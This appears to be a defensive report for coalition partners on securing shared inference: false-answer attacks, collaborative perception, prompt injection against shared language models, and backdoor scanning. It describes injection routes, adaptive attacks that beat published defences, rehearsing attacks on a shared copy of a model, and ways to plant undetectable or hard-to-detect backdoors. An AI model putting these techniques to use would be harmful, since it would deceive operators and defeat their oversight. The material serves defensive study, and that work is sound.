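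Training the network is much like training a classifier on altered images. In each step, the program picks random groups of participants to give false answers, searches for the false answers that do the most damage, and adjusts the network to give the right class anyway. With 17 participants and up to four giving false answers, there are 3,213 possible groups, and the program tried 300 in each step. With five participants and at most two giving false answers, there are only 15, so the program could try all of them. After training, the trimmed mean replaces the plain average inside the network.

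The experiments used 17 simulated participants with somewhat dissimilar data, four of which gave false answers. To see what each part of the defence contributed, the researchers compared versions of it by their lowest accuracy under five attacks. On CIFAR-10, this rose from 46.0% for the DeepSet network alone to 51.4% with adversarial training and trimming. It rose from 47.4% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only from 76.4% to 77.5% on news articles sorted by topic.

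The first increase is modest, given that repeated runs of the bare network varied by about four points. The second is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists the same CIFAR-100 figures for participants with more similar data, and its main comparison reports 63.7% for the complete rule under these five attacks.

All these figures also leave out a sixth attack, in which the liars adjust their answers step by step to do the most damage. The researchers excluded it because the network had trained against that very attack, which would have made the comparison unfair. A partner who wants to know the worst case should include it:

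| Data | Learned rule, no liars | Learned rule, worst attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | Plain average, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 48.2% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 49.6% | 44.9% | 39.3% |
| News articles | 86.2% | 77.5% | 55.3% | 54.9% |

Trimming alone barely improved on the plain average, except on CIFAR-100. The learned rule did much better on CIFAR-10 and the news articles, but four dishonest participants among 17 still made the group misclassify more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, too many for an officer to rely on it. Some of this weakness comes from the CIFAR-10 models, which were small networks trained from scratch and reached only 70.5% accuracy when every participant was honest. For the other two collections, the participants started from large pretrained models.

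The attack also requires the liars to know the merging rule and see every honest answer before they send their own. An intruder in A's server would have this knowledge, but E would not if the server keeps the answers secret until all have arrived. Another of the attacks does not need this knowledge, because each liar votes for the wrong class that its own model rates most likely. That attack lowered the learned rule's accuracy to 62.6% on CIFAR-10.

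Giving the liars more computing power did not help them. On the news articles, accuracy stayed at about 83% when they took 150 steps instead of the 50 used in training. A liar can change only a few probabilities, whereas someone altering a photograph can change thousands of values.

The smallest group in the experiments had ten members, three of them liars. On CIFAR-100 with very dissimilar data, the learned rule's worst result was 33.2% for this group, compared with 38.6% for 17 members with four liars and 50.7% for 25 with five. The share of liars also fell, from 30% to 20%, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. If two of five partners were liars, their share would be 40%, higher than in any of these tests.

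The learned rule also requires labelled examples on the server. Dhasade and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data, which for the drone partners would mean the host holding 1,000 photographs. Training the rule to withstand false answers took about an hour and a half instead of one to three minutes. A standing coalition can easily spare that time, but an ad-hoc group that gains and loses members during an operation would have to prepare rules for several group sizes in advance.

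### When false sensors blind the group

Researchers in distributed detection dealt with false answers before the term "federated inference" was in use. In the field's standard problem, many sensors watch for a target, and each sends one bit to a fusion centre, 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". The fusion centre then decides whether the target is present.

Suppose an honest sensor reports "present" 90% of the time when the target is there and 20% of the time when it isn't. A false sensor makes the same observation and reports the opposite. The share of all reports that say "present" is then:

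| False sensors | Target there | Target not there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 20% | 74% | 32% | 42 points |
| 40% | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

At 50%, the reports look the same whether or not there is a target. The fusion centre is then "blind", and can do no better than decide on what it believed beforehand. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that no smaller share of false sensors can blind it. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) gives the general formula

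α = 1 / (*P*₁,₀ + *P*₀,₁)

where α is the share of false sensors that blinds the centre, and the two *P*s are the probabilities that a false sensor turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Sensors that always lie have both at 1, which gives α = 0.5. Sensors that reverse only 80% of their reports would have to make up 62.5% of the network.

*Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites an earlier result that the probability of error still shrinks exponentially as sensors are added if, and only if, fewer than half are false. But the number of sensors needed rises steeply as the false share grows. With 40% false sensors, the difference in the table is a fifth of what it is with none, and the centre needs at least 25 times as many sensors for the same reliability. Five partners, two of them giving false answers, are also at 40%, and they can't compensate by adding a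 hundred more armed forces.

The proofs also assume that the honest sensors err independently. Five classifiers given the same photograph, or five drones in the same fog, tend to be wrong together. In the earlier example, one honest error was enough for D and E to win, and shared errors make that more likely.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) claims to get past the limit of one half. In its approach, a fusion centre treats the problem as a game in which each side makes its best choice without knowing the other's strategy, and can decide correctly even when more than half of the sensors are false. If 80% of sensors always lie, the reports are as informative as if 20% did, only reversed, so a centre that knew this could reverse its decision. In the one-bit model above, however, the liars could leave the centre with no information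 by reversing 62.5% of their reports instead of all of them. Partners who suspect that most of the group is false should leave it rather than look for a better merging rule.

### Sharing what the sensors see

So far, every partner has classified the same photograph. Vehicles and drones may instead share what each sees from its own position, so that A learns about a tank that a ridge hides from its camera. Researchers call this collaborative perception and study it mainly for self-driving cars.

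*CP-uniGuard* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of data that the vehicles can exchange: raw sensor data, finished results such as a box drawn around each detected object, and features, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Finished results need less bandwidth but make the combined picture more uncertain. Most work on the reliability of these systems has dealt with broken links, delays and errors in the vehicles' positions, and little with hostile members.

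The choice of what to share also affects how hard it is to send false data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes attacks on finished results as trivial, because the attacker only has to add or move a box. With raw data, the attacker has to fabricate laser measurements that make an object appear or disappear. Features are the hardest to falsify, because the false numbers must still have the intended effect after another vehicle has merged them with its own and run its detector.

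A member of the group has the means to do this. Vehicles can use each other's features only if they run compatible networks, so the operator gives every vehicle the same model. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) explains that anyone who takes over one vehicle gains its access to that model and to the features the others send. The attacker can then alter features within a distortion bound, as in attacks on images. In the threat model of *GLST* (2026), a defence published in July, the attacker uses the shared model to calculate a small change to his vehicle's features that hides an object, invents one or shifts an object's bounding box.

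ROBOSAC, an early defence, lets a vehicle test random subsets of its teammates. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), the vehicle compares what it sees alone to what it would see with a subset's help, and looks for a subset free of attackers. If A's drone tries its four partners in pairs and only E is false, three of the six pairs exclude E. If D is false too, only the pair of B and C excludes both. A would then lose the views of two drones, even if it found that pair at once.

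Comparing a partner's report with one's own view works poorly where cooperation is most useful. When B reports a tank behind the ridge, the report disagrees with A's view because A cannot see there. A's view may also be false. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control up to all but one of the vehicles, possibly including the one that does the checking. No majority vote can withstand that many, so a defence has to use information other than the number of vehicles that agree. The assumption is milder than that of Dhasade and colleagues in one respect, because the attacker must choose which vehicles to control before the attack begins and cannot switch.

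Several other defences measure how much each vehicle's features differ from the rest and give less influence to those that differ more. D's drone would again lose influence if it were the only one with a thermal camera. The method in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph* instead learns how consistent each pair of vehicles' observations are. That could help if both B and D can see behind the ridge, since each one's report can then support the other's. If only B can see there, no other partner can check its report.

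*GLST* is meant to defend against several attackers at once, but its threat model assumes that each computes its change independently and without seeing the honest vehicles' features. D and E could plan their changes together, and if the drones broadcast to the whole group, both would also see A, B and C's features. Partners who want to use such a defence should first test it against attackers who work together.

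### Letting rules decide whose answer counts

DAIS ITA's serverless system for federated inference uses automatically generated rules to set how much each base's reply counts. IBM's *Federated Inference Using Self-Generated Policy* presents the system as a remedy for broken links, data that the partners cannot share and poorly trained models, but not for a partner that lies.

Weights can protect the group or make it more vulnerable. Suppose E again sends (0, 1, 0) for the photograph of the tank. If E has a weight of 0.1 and the other four have 0.225 each, the group still reports a tank, by 0.495 to 0.415. But E could get a high weight by answering honestly until an important case arises. If E has a weight of 0.4 because its model did best in recent tests, and the others have 0.15 each, the group reports a truck, by 0.61 to 0.33.

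Verma and colleagues use each model only in the conditions that its data cover, so their system selects models instead of weighting them. If only one partner has data covering an input, a program chooses that partner's model, and if several do, it chooses a model merged from theirs. Three partners might produce five models: the original three, one merged from two of them, and one merged from all three.

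The selector solves a problem with the trimmed mean. If D is the only partner that can recognize a tank in snow, trimming may discard D's correct answer, whereas the selector would use only D's answer. But if E is the only partner with data from a certain valley, the selector relies on E alone to identify vehicles there. E could cause this by claiming to have data that it lacks.

The trust thresholds in the same work may apply only to certain labels. The drone partners could, for example, require more trust in E to accept "bus" than to accept "tank", because missing a tank is the more dangerous error. But no trust value describes a partner that gives honest answers on most days and false ones on a single day.

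The server could weight the answers by experience and still trim the extremes, since Dhasade and colleagues note that their analysis extends easily to weighted averages. Where only one partner has relevant data, there is nothing to trim, so the server should pass on that partner's answer as an unconfirmed report, with the photograph attached for an officer to look at before anyone acts.

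## Limiting prompt injection when partners share language models

An enemy can influence the language model that summarises the partners' field reports by writing something that a partner will collect. Suppose an enemy unit leaves a supply list in an abandoned position, and includes a sentence instructing any language model that reads it to describe the valley road as clear. D's soldiers photograph the list, D's model summarises it along with other documents, and D sends the summary to A.

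### Why the model cannot tell a report from an order

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The software around the model joins the operator's instructions and any reports it is given into a single sequence of tokens. The model is trained to follow instructions, but nothing in the sequence reliably shows whose instructions it should follow. An attacker can imitate a label such as "the report begins here" because the label is also just text.

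Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges has tricked into acting for them.

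### How an instruction crosses a border

D's model may copy the enemy's sentence into its summary, where A's model will read it. Or D's model may follow the instruction in it and write that the road is clear. In that case A receives a false statement but no instruction, so a program that searches incoming text for suspicious instructions will find nothing.

Many systems also search a database for relevant documents and add them to the model's input. If A stores D's summary in such a database, the instruction may not reach the model until somebody asks about the valley. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a demonstration of this kind of attack, called Morris II. A malicious email entered the database of an AI email assistant, which then wrote more emails containing the same instruction and sensitive information.

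The third carrier is an agent, a language model that can use tools, for example to search files or send messages. When A's agent asks D's agent for the latest sightings, A's agent takes in the reply as input, like any other text. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a paper on networks of agents, cites evidence that models may obey a malicious request from another agent even if they resist the same request when it comes directly.

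### Four dangers in a jointly trained model

Partners can also train a language model together, as the US nuclear laboratories have done. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, a perspective paper by researchers at South Korean universities and a defence institute, names four dangers for such models:

- **Data leakage:** an attacker questions the shared model repeatedly to extract secrets such as missile locations, has experts check the answers, and refines the questions.
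- **Free-riding:** a partner draws on what the others' data have taught the model but withholds its own.
- **Disruption:** an attacker introduces subtle errors into the model's reasoning about missions or equipment, and compares the merged model with a private version to improve the attack.
- **Misinformation:** an attacker puts false claims into his training data and weights, and the merged model carries them to every partner.

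The paper uses the term "prompt injection" loosely. It defines the attack as interference after deployment, as distinct from tampering with training data, but the misinformation attack it describes does tamper with training data. A free-rider doesn't need prompt injection either, because it can withhold its data. Limiting prompt injection would therefore solve only part of the problem, and the partners would still need defences against false updates and planted backdoors.

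On the technical side, the paper proposes a wargame in which some language models attack, others defend, and military experts review the results. Other models would then monitor the system in use, correct minor problems and refer serious ones to people. On the policy side, experts would set basic security requirements, language models would draft rules and assess their risks, and an oversight committee would approve them.

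The paper reports no experiments on the four attacks or the countermeasures, so it lists things to examine but does not estimate how likely they are. The monitoring models would also process the attacker's text, which could manipulate them too.

### Success rates against individual models

A public competition run by the company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes measured how often injections succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They placed text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent conceal what had happened in its final answer. In one scenario, which resembles the drone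 partners' problem, they had to make the agent mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of a summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. However, they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages an enemy writing a supply list would not have.

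The models date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, so partners should look for results on the model they use.

### Spread between cooperating agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They used 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each. Instructions hidden in the output of tools, including retrieved documents, succeeded in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages between agents in 31%. The researchers then added four defences:

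| Defence | Success through tool outputs | Success through agents' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions to the agents only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 9.5% | 31% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | 34% | 31% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 38% | 24% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% |

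The agents ran on models from 2024, and the figures give the highest rate among three models, so they are weak evidence about current models. The attack texts also stayed the same when the defences changed. Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all defences, although the rates for their four attack categories average 3.2%.

The result for signed messages probably would not hold in a coalition. A signature proves that a message came from D's agent and that nobody altered it on the way. But D's agent will still sign a harmful summary if it is already following the enemy's instruction, and a disloyal E can sign any message it chooses.

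Injected instructions do not always spread between agents. In a small trial, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the other two did not repeat it. In a system where one agent directed several others, a single request failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five.

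### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. In the paper's search attack, a language model proposes variations of an injection, a program tries them, and the most successful are used to develop the next round.

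Two of the defences try to separate trusted from untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the boundary between them, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors that screen text for injections, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected set of cases, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the search attack.

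Checks outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups by an adaptive program that tried to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed every secret when they had only their default safety settings. The only defense that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. But checking an answer for a known secret is easier than detecting that a summary fails to mention a tank.

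### Rehearsing on a shared copy

The weights help E less with text than with images, since Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. A copy of the language model mainly lets E practice attacks without being observed.

If one attempt in 200 succeeds, as with Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, an attacker without a copy of the model has to send about 200 texts to A's system for each success. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they can reveal an attacker who is still refining his method. If E has a copy, it makes the 199 failed attempts on its own computer, and A sees only the one that succeeds.

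That one attempt is also far more likely to work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models those attacks had fooled, at least half succeeded again. The reruns kept the same standing instructions and tools, so E would succeed less often if it had to guess them. Keeping A's instructions and tools secret helps somewhat, but the partners shouldn't depend on it. One defence tested by Nasr and colleagues failed against 76% of attacks that took no account of it and 95% of attacks designed by someone who knew how it worked.

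A could also read incoming reports with a separate model that E does not have. In the competition, attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had fooled the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A separate model therefore helps most if it is more resistant than the shared one, since E's rehearsed attack may well also work on a weaker model.

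The copy also makes data leakage harder to prevent, because E can query the model on its own computer for months with no limit on the number of queries. Each partner should therefore exclude from the joint training any secret it would not tell every other partner.

### One summary on its way from D to A

Before D's model reads the supply list, D's software can mark the text as untrusted and run it through a detector. Both measures take few resources and stop careless attacks, but the adaptive tests show that D should expect a careful attack to get through. Detectors also raise false alarms, and the one Paul and Nandy used flagged 2.3% of harmless texts.

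A stricter separation would replace the written summary with a form. D's model could fill in only a place, a time, a vehicle type and a number, and ordinary software would reject anything else, so the enemy's sentence could not reach A. The form would leave out details that an analyst might want, and the enemy's sentence could still make D's model enter a false value, such as "0" for the number of tanks.

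Before D sends the summary, software outside the model can search it for names of informants, coordinates of D's own units and other information that A must not receive. D can then sign the summary and attach a record of the documents used to produce it. The record matters more than the signature because A can see from it that part of the text came from the enemy.

A's agent should have very few privileges while it reads the summary. David C passes on the rule that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. If A wouldn't let D's officers redirect its drones, its agent must not be able to redirect them while it reads D's summary. Strictly applied, the rule would leave the agent with no privileges at all, because the supply list came from the enemy, who should have none. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes a looser "Rule of Two", under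 which an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself.

The software that controls the tools has to enforce the limits, since an instruction to the agent is only more text. In Paul and Nandy's test, restricting each agent's tools barely reduced how often injections succeeded, but it blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role. Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further by having the model only propose actions, while a program with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. According to SC Media, no mainstream agent product has adopted such a design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems against strong adaptive attackers, and describes the outcome as still unknown.

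If the agent then proposes to move a drone away from the valley, an officer should have to approve it. This follows guidance on agents that CISA (2026) and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts released on 1 May. According to CyberScoop, under the guidance the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The officer should see the original supply list next to the request, because a manipulated agent may give a plausible reason for a harmful proposal. Approval also loses its value if the officer has to grant it a hundred times a day.

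*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition updated in September, keeps this advice. On that basis, A's agent should not control drones and could at most sort and file non-sensitive reports.

None of these limits catches a false summary that the road is clear, because the agent can write it without using a forbidden tool or asking for approval. The harmful decision comes later, when an officer reads the summary and sends a convoy. To check the summary, the officer needs evidence that did not pass through the same model, such as a recent drone photograph of the road or D's original documents.

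## Testing a partner's model before accepting it

Suppose D, the only partner whose drones fly over snow, has trained a new vehicle classifier on its own photographs and offers it to the other four, who have seen neither the photographs nor the training. Before A loads the classifier onto a drone, it could work through six steps:

1. Establish where the model came from and how D trained it.
2. Verify D's digital signature on the file.
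3. Test the model on photographs that D has never seen.
4. Attack it with altered images and painted vehicles.
5. Scan it for backdoors.
6. Write down the conditions under which the approval holds.

The first two steps take little effort and can make the remaining steps unnecessary, since a file of unknown origin is hardly worth testing. The same procedure suits a model that all five partners trained together, because any of them may have tampered with it.

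### Origin and signature

A provenance document sets out a model's history. D's should name the model it started from, the people who took and labelled the photographs, the training program and its settings, and everyone who could have changed any of these. The starting model matters because few developers train a model from scratch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. It describes an attacker who downloads a public model, plants a backdoor in it and uploads it again under a similar name. If D had built on such a copy, D would pass the backdoor on without knowing it.

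A should ask D for the starting model itself as well as its name. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect in a model adapted from a known original, because the tester can examine how the two sets of weights differ. They also recommend comparing the network's design with the published one. An attacker can hide a backdoor in the design, but most developers use well-known designs, so any deviation stands out and D would have to justify it.

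To sign the model file, D's software calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with D's secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with D's public key, which it should have received separately, for instance at a meeting. If the check succeeds, A has the file that D signed, but its contents may still be harmful.

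### What ordinary tests prove

A should use its own photographs for the third step, because D may have trained on any that it has seen. Suppose A picks 3,000 at random from those its drones took last month, and the model classifies every one correctly. If the model fails on a share *p* of such photographs, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% for *p* = 0.001. A can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of photographs like these. Testers use a rule of thumb for this: no failures in *n* trials puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*.

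A real classifier would make some mistakes. If it made 150 errors in 3,000 photographs, the measured error rate would be 5% and the upper limit would be about 5.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which can easily be false for drone video. If the 3,000 photographs show only 30 vehicles, a hundred times each, the model may get a given vehicle right in all its pictures or in none. A then has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and even a perfect score only puts an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

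These checks do not cover a backdoor. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 carries the mark that makes the model answer "bus". There is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 photographs contains the mark, and if one does, A sees an error that looks like any other. If the enemy is saving the mark for an offensive, A's photographs cannot contain it.

Once A knows the mark, testing is easy. Even if the trigger works only 30% of the time, the model has a 97% chance of mislabelling at least one of ten photographs of different marked tanks as a "bus". But A can't find out which mark to paint by testing the model on more ordinary photographs.

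A's photographs also lack snow, which is why it wants D's model. A could test the model in snow by flying its own drone alongside D's for a few days. Otherwise it has to rely on the accuracy D reports.

### Attacking the model

In the fourth step, A plays the enemy, and it has to decide how much this enemy knows. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, measured how much knowledge helps. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it with altered images, using a simple method that changes each image in one step:

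| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attacker's knowledge made little difference here because the network had no defence, so even the least informed attacker ruined its accuracy. Knowledge matters more after adversarial training. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model trained this way had 77% accuracy against an outsider but only 30% against a participant who had the weights. If D only lets A send images to the model and see the answers, A may measure the higher figure and miss the lower one. A should insist on the weights, which its drones will need anyway.

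Altered images stand in for an intruder between the camera and the classifier, and painted vehicles for an enemy in the field.

A should also attack the surrounding software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attackers with access to a system often find a conventional cyber attack on its AI components more practical than a mathematically calculated alteration. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends extending the usual cybersecurity tests with attacks on the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the AI component.

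### Scanning for backdoors

TrojAI, which started work in 2020, concentrated on cases where someone receives a finished model and can see little or none of its training data. NIST and other test teams trained clean and poisoned models and kept some of them secret. Research groups then submitted programs that estimated the probability that each secret model contained a backdoor.

The groups settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has others to compare them with, but large networks obscure the traces of a backdoor.

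Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign all kinds of images to that class. If the model needs a 300-pixel patch to label other vehicles "tank" or "truck" but only a 12-pixel patch to label them "bus", the 12-pixel patch may be a planted trigger. The search takes a lot of computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

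The programme scored detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the highest scores listed for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Models scanned | Date of the round | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
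| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

A could not count on such scores for D's model. Scores vary widely between detectors. On the image classifiers of February 2021, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61. The teams also tuned their detectors to each round, and many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and how long a model had trained. NIST warns that the scores apply only to the data set in question and do not indicate a detector's general quality. To measure how well a detector works on vehicle classifiers, A would have to train some of its own, plant backdoors in half of them, and scan them all.

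The perfect score for language models calls for similar caution. One of the detectors behind it, BAIT, tries every word or piece of a word as the start of a hidden response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to what follows. This works when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence. If the trigger instead made the model that summarises field reports leave out tanks, there would be no fixed sentence to find, and BAIT would have much less evidence of a backdoor.

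The poisoned models in that round also responded to their triggers more than 95% of the time. When the test teams ran the four top detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder to find by making its trigger less reliable. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers had made little difference, with a typical loss of less than 0.05.

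### What an alarm means

Suppose A's detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. What A should conclude from the result depends on how likely it thought a backdoor was before the scan:

| Suspicion before the scan | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |

If A trusts D and has no sign of a break-in, most alarms will be false. If intruders were in D's network during training, a clean scan still leaves a 2.7% chance of a backdoor, which may be too high for a classifier that decides which vehicles an officer looks at.

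Some false alarms point to real faults. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural" trojans by learning a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If every bus in D's photographs stood on a paved road, the classifier might call a tank on a road a bus. An enemy could exploit that error even though D had planted nothing. Adversarial training was also sometimes associated with false alarms, which is a problem for partners who rely on it.

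A reconstructed trigger can help A decide if somebody recognises it. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at triggers that programs had reconstructed from a poisoned image classifier and chose from eight descriptions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. FEUD, a tool developed within TrojAI, worked well on some small patches: 92% of people recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley, though only 17% recognised a strawberry. When the trigger was a texture, such as elephant skin or wood grain, between 5% and 27% chose correctly. A camouflage pattern is probably more like the textures than the smiley.

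Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. It works less well when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger resembles ordinary data.

If A finds a backdoor, it might try to repair the model. The most successful method reported for TrojAI's street-sign classifiers compares the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects the activity on the new image. This reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96% or more. However, the method was trained on other poisoned street-sign classifiers, and in a separate test with reference images from a different field, attack success was 29%. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved. A would do better to send the model back and have D retrain it once both have found out how the backdoor got in.

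### Backdoors that no scan can find

Better detectors will not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. In outline, the attacker adds a hidden check for a valid signature in the finest details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise it answers normally. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model cannot find any input on which its answer differs from the clean version's. Even a tester who had intercepted some triggered images could not make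 a new one.

This version hides the backdoor only from a tester who cannot look inside the model, which is another reason for A to insist on the weights. In the second construction, the attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. Even a tester who has the complete model and all the training data can't distinguish the resulting model from a clean one.

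The proof of the second result covers two simple kinds of model, random-feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not cover the deep networks that recognise vehicles, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. The signature trigger also needs exact pixel values, so it is more useful to an intruder who can change image files than to an enemy who paints tanks.

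The result also limits what A can learn from the fourth step. If a training method produced perfectly robust models, an attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method could supply a model that looked just as robust, but he could change its answer on any image by altering the image slightly. If A then failed to fool D's model, A could conclude only that it lacks the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They look for protection in the training instead, where the trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed program with random numbers it did not choose. Five partners are well placed to supply these numbers. Each commits to a secret number, all reveal their numbers together, and the program uses the sum, which is unpredictable if even one partner chose its number at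 random.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It also suits a trainer who contributes only computing power, but D also supplies the photographs and may have mislabelled them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive further training, so A cannot rely on a few rounds of training with its own photographs to remove it.

### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

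A test programme this long is worth the effort only if somebody could carry out the attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by driving a Jeep around a property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches designed to hide it. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection models. Adding the patches to the images digitally reduced detection to almost zero. The printed patches interfered at about 100 feet, where the models mistook the Jeep for two separate objects, but had no effect higher up because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

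Researchers concluded that hiding from a distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, and that such attacks threaten American military systems less than academic research implies. Even if a patch worked on 99% of frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, the detector would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. The vehicle could stay hidden for longer stretches if the successful frames come in long runs, which seems likely when consecutive frames look alike.

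The results for radar were similar. In a simulation, metal corner reflectors on vehicles lowered a detection model's score from 57% to 32%. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which draw attention to the vehicles the enemy wants to hide.

This evidence is only partly reassuring for A. RAND's attacker fails largely because he struggles to learn enough about the model and cannot control the distance, but a hostile partner already has the model and knows how high the other four fly. The patch also had to fool a model that nobody had sabotaged. An attacker who plants a trigger in the model can make the trigger as large and plain as he likes. The trial does show why A should photograph its painted vehicles from the heights it will use in operations.

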